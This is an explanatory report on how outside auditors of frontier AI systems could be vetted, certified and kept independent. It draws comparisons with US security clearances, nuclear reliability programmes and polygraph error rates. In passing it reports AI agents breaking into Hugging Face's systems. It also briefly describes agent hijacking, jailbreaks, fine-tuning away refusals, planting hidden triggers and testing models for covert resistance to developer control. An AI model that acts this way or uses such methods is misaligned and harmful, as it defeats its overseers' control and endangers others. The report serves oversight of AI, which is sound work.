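# Vetting and certifying the people who audit advanced AI systems

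## Who audits advanced AI systems and what a gatekeeper can check

An AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that checks an AI system, or the developer's safety practices, against a standard or a claim. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Many auditors rely on evaluators' results, and some organisations do both jobs. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults) interchangeably.

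Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They have usually given outside auditors access under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Pressure for firmer arrangements grew in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audit. Each company still has to choose an auditor, and any government that wants to rely on the findings has to decide which auditors' findings to accept.

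### What an outside audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what auditors do. It divides their work into verification, or checking whether a specific claim is true (such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used), and evaluation, or measuring the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. Both depend on information that the developer does not publish.

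Testing the model is the most familiar part of an audit. Evaluators give it questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They test for dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology, and for bad behaviour, such as lying. They can do much of this through the same interface that customers use, but they need more access to estimate the worst case. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions of a model without its safety guardrails, which show what could happen if the guardrails failed.

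Tests alone cannot establish whether a company followed its own rules before releasing a model, so an auditor also reads incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a broader exercise of this kind, in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed whole companies. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. They also approved which private details METR could disclose.

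Records have gaps, so auditors also interview staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, explains that employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

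The last part is security, where auditors check whether a thief or a disloyal employee could take customer data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, already do much of this in other industries.

How deep an audit goes determines what its staff must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

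- At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system, takes the company's statements largely at face value and makes standard disclosures of its conflicts of interest. They put the cost, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000.
- The next level lasts months, relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves and may cost $1 million or more. It calls for accredited organisations and for cooling-off periods, fixed times that must pass between working for a company and auditing it, or the reverse.
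- At the third level the auditors' pay must come from someone other than the company under audit.
- The highest level aims to catch deliberate deception and may require auditors with security clearances.

The two upper levels could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither of them feasible yet.

### Who does the work now

Non-profit research groups have the most visible role. They are strongest at designing tests for behaviour that nobody has measured before. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools in October 2026. The next month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers'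 control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI.

These teams are small for the amount of material. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

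Governments have their own testers, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. It reports that CAISI's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. The mix of expertise helped because the attack drew on both conventional security skills and knowledge of how AI agents fail.

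Specialist firms sell narrower skills. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the security company Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The comparison is fair because helping a developer fix its models, though useful, is a different service from checking the developer on the public's behalf.

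Accountants and consultants are newer to the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues include accounting and law firms among potential auditors. Accounting firms know how to check claims against records, test internal controls and handle a client's confidential papers. They have less experience designing experiments on a model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialist AI groups. Chiodo thinks any such team needs an expert to match every role on the development side.

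Choosing between public and private auditors also means trading independence against flexibility. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other fields, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They judge that public bodies have the greatest potential for independence and can gain access through clearances and legal powers, but cannot easily move staff and money around. Auditors chosen by the company are more flexible but have a motive to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. Stein and colleagues would therefore involve public bodies directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much governance and security auditing to private firms under public oversight. Their study did not measure which regimes work best, so their advice rests on matching types of auditor to types of risk.

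### Three questions about a person

A gatekeeper may be a developer, a government or a professional body. Whoever it is, it can ask three things about a would-be auditor.

Vetting means checking someone's background to judge whether they can be trusted with sensitive information or access. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Frontier developers also have secrets to protect, and an outsider with access to a model's internals is a security risk to them.

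Can this person do the work? Exams, past experience and samples of earlier audits all bear on this.

To judge whether an auditor is free to report what they find, gatekeepers usually check for conflicts of interest, which are financial, employment or personal ties that could bias the auditor's judgement.

A candidate can pass some checks and fail others. Helen, a hypothetical researcher, spent five years at a frontier developer designing tests of whether new models were safe to release. She left in the spring and still owns shares in the company, which now needs an auditor. People in her position are common. She would pass vetting, because her record is clean and the company trusted her with its model weights for years. She would also pass any sensible test of competence, since few people know the systems better. But she would fail a conflict-of-interest check, because a damning report would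 cost her money.

How badly she fails depends on whose rule applies. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which rules her out. Brundage and colleagues would bar her from leading the audit but could let her join it if she discloses the shares. They suggest that people who recently left a developer work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Selling the shares would help, but shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and a cooling-off period might still keep her out. Sending her to audit a rival doesn't solve the problem, because bad news about the rival could raise the value of her shares.

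Other candidates fail for different reasons. An accountant with no ties to the industry may meet the secrecy and independence requirements but not know how to test a model. Export controls may restrict what a non-citizen expert can see, even one with a spotless record.

Personal ties are only part of the third question, because a contract can restrict what an auditor without such ties may publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a notice from November 2026, describes one set of terms. Transluce, a non-profit lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week project, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's agreement with Anthropic is looser. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The same evaluator would be freer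 to publish under METR's agreement than under Transluce's, and a background check would not reveal this difference.

Transluce's terms also show that the developer is currently the gatekeeper. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A developer has good reason to check whether auditors will leak its secrets, but it is a poor judge of whether they are independent enough, because it benefits if they are not.

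### Checking a person and checking an organisation

An audit firm can have faults that none of its employees has. If one client supplies most of the firm's income, the firm has a reason to please that client even if no employee owns shares in it. In financial auditing, dependence on a client is often treated as a concern once that client supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those thresholds can work for AI, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. A well-run firm can also send an inexperienced team, or a qualified lead auditor can lend their name to an audit that a subcontractor really carries out. Checking the firm will not catch these problems, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally.

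Official labels differ in whom they cover and how much they require.

| Term | Who holds it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person or organisation | Entry on an official list, which may require disclosure without any test of skill |
| Certification | A person | A statement by an outside body that the holder has met a set standard of competence, usually by exam and experience |
| Accreditation | An organisation | Recognition by an authority that the holder is competent to audit or certify others |
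| Licence | A person or organisation | Government permission without which the holder may not do the work |

Only a licence, by definition, bars anyone who lacks it from doing the work. The rest become barriers when a law or a customer requires them. Some US bills and laws create another category, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which is an outside assessor of AI risk that a government has licensed or designated. In January 2026, accreditation for frontier AI auditors was still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues called for a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

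### Two kinds of error

Every vetting process admits some people who pose a risk and wrongly flags some trustworthy people as risks. The second error is called a false positive. For a given method, a stricter threshold admits fewer risky people but produces more false positives.

A fairly accurate background check can still reject mostly honest applicants, because they far outnumber those who would leak what they saw. In a hypothetical pool of 400 people applying to audit frontier developers, four would leak. The check catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the other 396, or about 20 people. It therefore rejects about 23 applicants, most of them trustworthy, and still lets one leaker in.

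Requiring auditors to pass several gates can exclude more qualified people than any one gate would. If each of three gates passes 90% of the people it should, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 73% of those people get through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In AI the gates are related, because jobs that teach people to audit frontier models often also pay them in shares, as Helen's did. A strict rule on conflicts of interest therefore removes skilled people at a higher rate than unskilled ones. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own equity in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

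Competence is also hard to test because an exam may have low validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of the ability to audit well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Examiners can test knowledge of today's methods, but a high mark may be a poor guide to who would find a serious fault.

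A wrong admission is also easier to notice than a wrong exclusion. It may be exposed by a leak or a missed danger, and people will then ask who approved the auditor, whereas nobody learns what a rejected person would have found. Gatekeepers who are held responsible only for visible mistakes therefore have good reason to be too strict.

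## Security clearances in nuclear and defence work

The United States runs one of the world's largest systems for vetting people who handle secrets, and its rules are public, so it is a natural starting point for designing background checks for AI auditors. In fiscal year 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carried out about 426,400 investigations for Secret clearances and 142,800 for Top Secret ones, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). A clearance covers only trustworthiness, but nuclear regulators also need inspectors who understand reactors and have no stake in the plants they inspect, so they have added checks for competence and conflicts of interest.

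### One applicant's route to a clearance

Marcus, a hypothetical engineer, designs cooling systems, and a defence contractor wants him for a Top Secret project. He is a US citizen, as clearance holders normally must be. His wife's parents live abroad. He once fell behind on his credit cards after losing a job, and he smoked cannabis at university.

Marcus cannot apply for a clearance himself. According to DCSA's *FAQS*, only the employing organisation can decide that a job needs one and start the process. His employer also needed its own clearance before it could access classified material. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a company can get one only if a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a specific contract. An expert whom no agency or cleared company has hired therefore cannot get a clearance, however trustworthy they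 are.

After the employer starts the process, the applicant fills in a long electronic questionnaire, signs releases that let investigators see personal records and gives fingerprints, according to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*. Investigators compare the applicant's answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

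An adjudicator then decides whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), the agency makes 85% of federal clearance decisions. Adjudicators in every agency apply the same 13 guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issues as the government's Security Executive Agent. For each guideline, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and circumstances that may excuse those facts.

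| Guideline | Example of a concern | Example of what may excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting sabotage or espionage | Not knowing a group's unlawful aims, and leaving on learning of them |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a government could apply pressure | Contact too casual and rare to create a risk |
| C. Foreign preference | Taking a post in a foreign government | US permission to take the post |
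| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | Conduct that is private, consensual and discreet |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire | Correcting the lie before anyone raises it |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Job loss or illness, followed by responsible repayment |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving or habitual binge drinking | Completed treatment and a record of moderation |
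| H. Drugs and substance misuse | Illegal drug use | Use long ago and unlikely to recur |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that may impair judgement | A treatable condition and steady treatment |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences | Time without reoffending, or a good work record |
| K. Handling protected information | Disclosing classified or company secrets | An accident that the person reported promptly |
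| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation | Giving up the work when told of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system | A minor misuse meant only to save time |

Marcus should pass. His debts followed a job loss, and he has repaid them. His cannabis use was more than ten years ago. His in-laws matter only if a foreign government could use them to pressure him, which depends on the country and on what they do there. If he still used cannabis, however, no agency could clear him, because Congress has forbidden agencies to clear current users of illegal drugs and allows no waiver. Deliberately hiding a problem that the form asks about would also raise a new concern under Guideline E, and could hurt his chances more than the problem itself.

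Adjudicators weigh all of this together, including how serious and how recent each problem was, how old the person was at the time and how likely it is to happen again. Under the guidelines, "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". In the terms of the previous section, the government has chosen a strict threshold and accepts more false positives as a result.

None of the 13 guidelines tests technical skill. Guideline M concerns misuse of computers, so engineers with equally clean records get the same result regardless of ability. The guidelines also do little about the conflicts of interest that matter in an audit. Under Guideline F, adjudicators look for debts and unexplained money, not legally acquired shares in an American company. The conflicts of interest that Guideline L covers are those with a person's duty to protect information.

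Some of the listed concerns could count against a good auditor. Under Guideline E, adjudicators may hold a past breach of client confidentiality against an applicant. Someone who broke a confidentiality agreement to expose a danger could therefore have trouble getting cleared, even though the breach is evidence that they report what they find.

If the adjudicator is inclined to refuse the clearance, DCSA sends Marcus a statement of reasons, and he can then put his case to an administrative judge. DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* explains that an Appeal Board can review the judge's ruling, and that a person who loses there must wait a year before reapplying. For military and civilian government staff, however, the judge only recommends a decision to a board in the person's own service or department, according to the *Personal Appearance Program* page from the Defense Office of Hearings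 and Appeals (DOHA).

The appeal offers less protection than a criminal trial or even an ordinary lawsuit. Under the standard Jones quotes in *DOHA Hearings*, the government needs only "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance" of evidence for its concerns, so it does not have to show that they are more likely than not to be true. Jones follows one software engineer who received a statement of reasons in May 2025 and a final refusal 266 days later. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days.

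People stay under review after they receive a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but it now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. DCSA ended the periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that contractors' staff must still update their questionnaires every five years.

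Continuous vetting should catch problems sooner, but someone has to investigate each alert. The Performance Accountability Council oversees federal vetting, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that alert cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complain that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, with no deadline for resolving it.

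### What nuclear work adds

If Marcus moved to a nuclear weapons laboratory, he would need an access authorisation from the Department of Energy. Of the two main levels, Q requires the same depth of investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and L the same as a Secret clearance. These authorisations cover Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials, and can also cover the materials themselves. The department judges applicants by the same national guidelines used for defence clearances, so it doesn't assess anything extra. However, Congress has barred agencies from giving access to Restricted Data, without a waiver, to anyone who has served a year or more in prison for a crime or whom the armed forces dismissed dishonourably.

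The department asks more of people who work directly with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons material. Under its Human Reliability Program, set out in 10 CFR part 712, they must already hold a Q authorisation and must requalify every year. A supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them and a psychologist evaluates them. Security staff then review their file again. They also face random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. A manager can remove someone from sensitive duties immediately if there is reason to doubt their reliability.

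The programme exists because a clearance is mainly a judgement about a person's past. A loyal technician with a clean record can still be dangerous near a warhead if he is drunk or having a breakdown. The annual reviews check whether the person is fit to do the work now.

Most workers at civilian nuclear power plants never see classified information and hold no clearance, but they could damage a reactor. Under 10 CFR 73.56, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires plant operators to vet anyone who will enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. The operator verifies the person's identity, education and work history, runs credit and criminal record checks, and speaks to people who know the applicant. The applicant also takes a standard psychological test, followed by a clinical interview if the scores raise concerns. After vetting, colleagues and supervisors must report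 worrying behaviour. Each year the operator must also conduct random drug and alcohol tests equal in number to at least half its workforce.

The operator decides who gets in, and the Commission sets the standard and inspects how the operator applies it. Frontier developers also decide which outsiders enter their offices, but no regulator sets a common standard or checks how they decide.

### How the Commission qualifies its own inspectors

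The Commission's inspectors pass all three gates. For trust, they need a clearance, as the Commission's employees generally do.

Testing competence takes much longer. Under Inspection Manual Chapter 1245, the Commission's qualification programme for reactor inspectors, recruits study the regulations and the technology, take courses that end in examinations, train on control-room simulators and go on inspections with qualified colleagues. After the basic stage, they may carry out limited tasks under supervision. Full qualification requires training in a specialty and an oral examination before a board, and the whole process can take about two years. Qualified inspectors must then take refresher training. The programme lets examiners see candidates do parts of the job, which a written exam alone would not.

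To keep its inspectors independent, the Commission bars them from owning securities in listed companies, including reactor operators. The ban also applies to their spouses and minor children, and it covers investment funds that concentrate on the listed companies. Under general federal ethics rules, new employees normally stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year. The Commission also limits how long resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, can stay at one site, so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff.

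Marcus could therefore join the Commission from a reactor company. He would have to sell his shares in it and, for the first year, leave its plants to other inspectors. He could still use his experience at the many plants that other companies own. The same rules would leave a former employee of a frontier AI developer with far fewer companies to audit, because there are only a handful of them.

The Commission also pays people while they learn. The previous section showed how three separate requirements can shrink a pool of good candidates, but that calculation assumed that applicants must meet all three when they apply. An employer that trains its own inspectors can recruit people who are trustworthy and independent and teach them the rest, but a developer that needs an outside auditor next month doesn't have time to do this.

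Even three gates do not guarantee a good inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Deposits from the leak had built up for years, and the Commission's inspectors had not recognised the danger. The Commission's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the agency's decision to let the plant keep running. Rules about inspectors' shareholdings could not have prevented that, because the agency's concern did not arise from anyone's personal investments.

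### How often the check is wrong

The government does not publish an error rate for clearance decisions. The Performance Accountability Council's regular measures cover speed, backlogs and enrolment in continuous vetting. An error rate would be hard to calculate because people who fail never get the chance to show that they would have kept the secrets, and a spy who passes may go undetected for decades.

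Researchers know much more about the polygraph, or lie detector, which some agencies use as part of vetting. It records breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The Department of Energy began planning polygraph screening for about 800 employees in March 1999, after the government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at its Los Alamos laboratory, of spying for China. Congress extended the plan to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the following year, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information.

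*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, calculates how polygraph screening would perform on a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, if the test had an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An index of 0.90 therefore does not mean that 90% of results are right. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading has to be before someone fails.

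| Result | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

With the strict setting, the test catches most of the spies but also wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees, or 16% of them. The lenient setting passes nearly all the loyal employees, but also eight of the ten spies.

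The share of people failing the test who really are spies follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *b* is the base rate (the share of spies in the whole group), *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of loyal people who fail, then:

share of failures who are spies = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For the strict setting, *s* is 0.8, *b* is 0.001 and *f* is 0.16. The answer is about 0.005, or one in 200.

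Almost all of the trouble comes from the base rate, because very few employees are spies. If police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those flagged would be guilty. The test can therefore be useful to a detective who already has suspects but nearly useless for screening a whole workforce. Among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, it would flag eight of the spies. For even half of those flagged to be spies, it could flag no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, a false-positive rate of 0.08%, which is about 200 times lower than in the police example.

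Real polygraphs probably do worse than the example. The National Research Council considered an index of 0.90 higher than anyone should expect in the field. It drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the liar knew exactly what they were lying about. Security screening questions are vaguer, so people may not be sure whether an old conversation counts as revealing secrets. A trained spy might also learn to control the responses the polygraph measures.

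The Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. It thought polygraphs probably have some value in deterring misconduct and prompting confessions, since people who believe the test works may admit things before or during it. But officials who trust the test may relax their other precautions.

Later research has not settled how accurate the polygraph is. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2018) reviewed 15 years of further studies of the most common type of test. In this test the examiner compares a person's reactions to the questions that matter with those to questions that almost anyone would answer untruthfully or with some doubt. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar found that the quality of research had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still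 stood.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, were more favourable to the polygraph. They combined 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between the test's results and the truth, where 1 would be perfect. They also found that the test worked better when people had more at stake, which counts against the complaint that laboratory studies overstate its accuracy. Handler worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology, and the team deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as weak.

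The disagreement matters a great deal in a criminal case but much less in screening. Some supporters of the polygraph put its accuracy at 90% or better. A test that caught nine of the ten spies and cleared 90% of loyal staff would still accuse 999 loyal people, and fewer than one in 100 of those who failed would be a spy. Honts and colleagues themselves accept that the base rate in national security screening is likely to be very low.

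Unlike a polygraph, a full background investigation draws on many kinds of evidence and lets investigators follow up a doubtful answer. The guidelines also forbid agencies to punish anyone solely because of a polygraph reading. But disloyal people are still rare among those investigated, so most people with warning signs such as debt or foreign relatives will be loyal.

Several well-known spies held clearances for years:

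- Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while spending far more than his salary.
- Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph in 1994 while she was spying for Cuba.
- Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for two decades before his arrest in 2001. The FBI had never given him a polygraph.
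- Jonathan Toebbe, a navy nuclear engineer, held both a Top Secret clearance and a Q authorisation when he tried to sell submarine reactor designs to another country. The FBI found out because that country handed over his letter.

These four cases show that vetting misses people, but with millions having held clearances, they cannot show how often. They also show that different checks fail in different ways. Ames's spending was the kind of evidence that Guideline F now covers, and investigators could have found it in bank records. Montes spied out of conviction and took little money, so a financial check would have found nothing.

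### Waiting times, backlog and cost

If Marcus applied now for a first Top Secret clearance, he could expect to wait about eight months. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff as 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. For Top Secret, the opening paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudicator's decision 126, so more than half the wait comes after the investigation ends.

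Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects government-wide figures for April to June 2026 of 146 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, and 82 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those needing Secret clearances. These are down from 220 and 109 days in the summer of 2025 but still about twice the targets of 75 and 40 days.

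Even the official numbers may be unreliable. The Performance Accountability Council's main report shows a backlog of 121,000 DCSA cases for that quarter, while its supplement shows more than 152,000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a December 2025 review that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a recruitment site. Both backlog figures are far below the peak of 725,000 in April 2018 but above the January 2026 level of about 100,000.

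The computer system behind the process is projected to cost $4.6 billion, and the government had meant to have it working by 2019, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. In a 2026 report, GAO found that the programme still had no reliable schedule. Employers may also have to pay people who cannot yet do the work they were hired for.

About 80% of workers going through federal vetting can start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to incomplete data from agencies. That check took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in the latest quarter. Moving a worker who already has a clearance takes about two days within the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. An AI audit that had to start within weeks would therefore favour people who already held clearances, whether or not they were the best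 at testing models.

The delays also deter people the government would have approved. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but it does not estimate how many.

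## Vetting outsiders who are given access to frontier models

A clearance protects government secrets, but most of what an outside evaluator sees at a frontier developer belongs to the company, so the developer chooses whom to let in and how closely to check them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what could go wrong. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google funded the project.

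### What an evaluator could leak or misuse

The damage an evaluator could do depends on how much access they have to the model. Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers but can't see how it works. Even this carries risks. Someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models this way through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. Evaluators also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and a leaked jailbreak would help attackers. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards, a malicious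 evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

AL2, or grey-box access, gives evaluators partial access to a model's inner workings. They might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and a skilled person can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. They might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

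AL3, or white-box access, covers everything, including the model's weights and training data. Someone who copied the weights could run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back.

Evaluators want deeper access because it makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, and AL3 when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the result. A bad evaluator could therefore do the most harm in the most important tests, because those give the deepest access.

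Hurel and colleagues list seven risks and rate how much each kind of access adds to them.

| Risk | What happens | Access rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | Reading the model's internals |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Training data |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Changing the internals |
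| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | Asking questions; changing the internals |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Reading the internals; training data; test results |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's login | Computing infrastructure |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the project ends, and an attacker uses it | Changing the internals; connected tools; computing infrastructure |

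Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, such as using a model to automate cyberattacks, as a possible result of the others. Their ratings are judgements based on published research, reported incidents and the workshops, and they expect other people to revise them.

A background check could help against theft, reconstruction, manipulation and the deliberate misuse of a jailbreak. It helps much less with the other risks in the table, because an honest evaluator can still misplace a file or lose a password to a phishing email. Approving the right people is also not enough without controls on what they receive. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with their copies, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

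Hurel and colleagues say little about checking people. Their safeguards include "security screening of personnel" against model theft and "third-party vetting" against weaponisation, and they suggest that an evaluator's access could depend on clearance or on the scope of the test. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for both safeguards but do not specify what a check should cover or what should disqualify someone. Most of their other safeguards concern computers, procedures and contracts.

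### Why some tests need secret knowledge

An examiner testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to judge whether its answers are right. The facts needed to check answers about nuclear weapons are largely Restricted Data, so the examiner needs government authorisation. Much more of the relevant biology and computer science is public, but governments hold classified information about what hostile groups are attempting and about undisclosed software flaws. A biologist without a security clearance can test a model on published science but may not know which step has held real weapons programmes back.

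In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that any review before a model's release should draw on classified information. Sexton expects private auditors to find that information harder to get than a government agency would.

A model's answers can be sensitive even if the examiner uses no secret information in the test. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a biological, nuclear or cyber test could lead a model to produce information that US export law controls, even if it is not classified. Showing that information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so a company may need a licence before that person can run the test.

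The government can also restrict a whole model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and removed its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A similar order during an audit would force every foreign evaluator to stop work, whatever they were testing.

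### Requiring a full clearance

Lin, a hypothetical biologist, tests models for biological risks at a non-profit in San Francisco. She is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and has lived in the United States for nine years. If developers admitted only evaluators with a security clearance, she could not do her job, because clearances normally go only to US citizens.

The main advantage of a security clearance is that the government can consult intelligence files that private screening companies cannot see. A clearance would also let evaluators run tests that depend on classified information.

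But security clearances take too long for short projects. A first Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, while Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If clearance were required, an uncleared group with a better test could not get cleared before the release.

### Matching the check to the access

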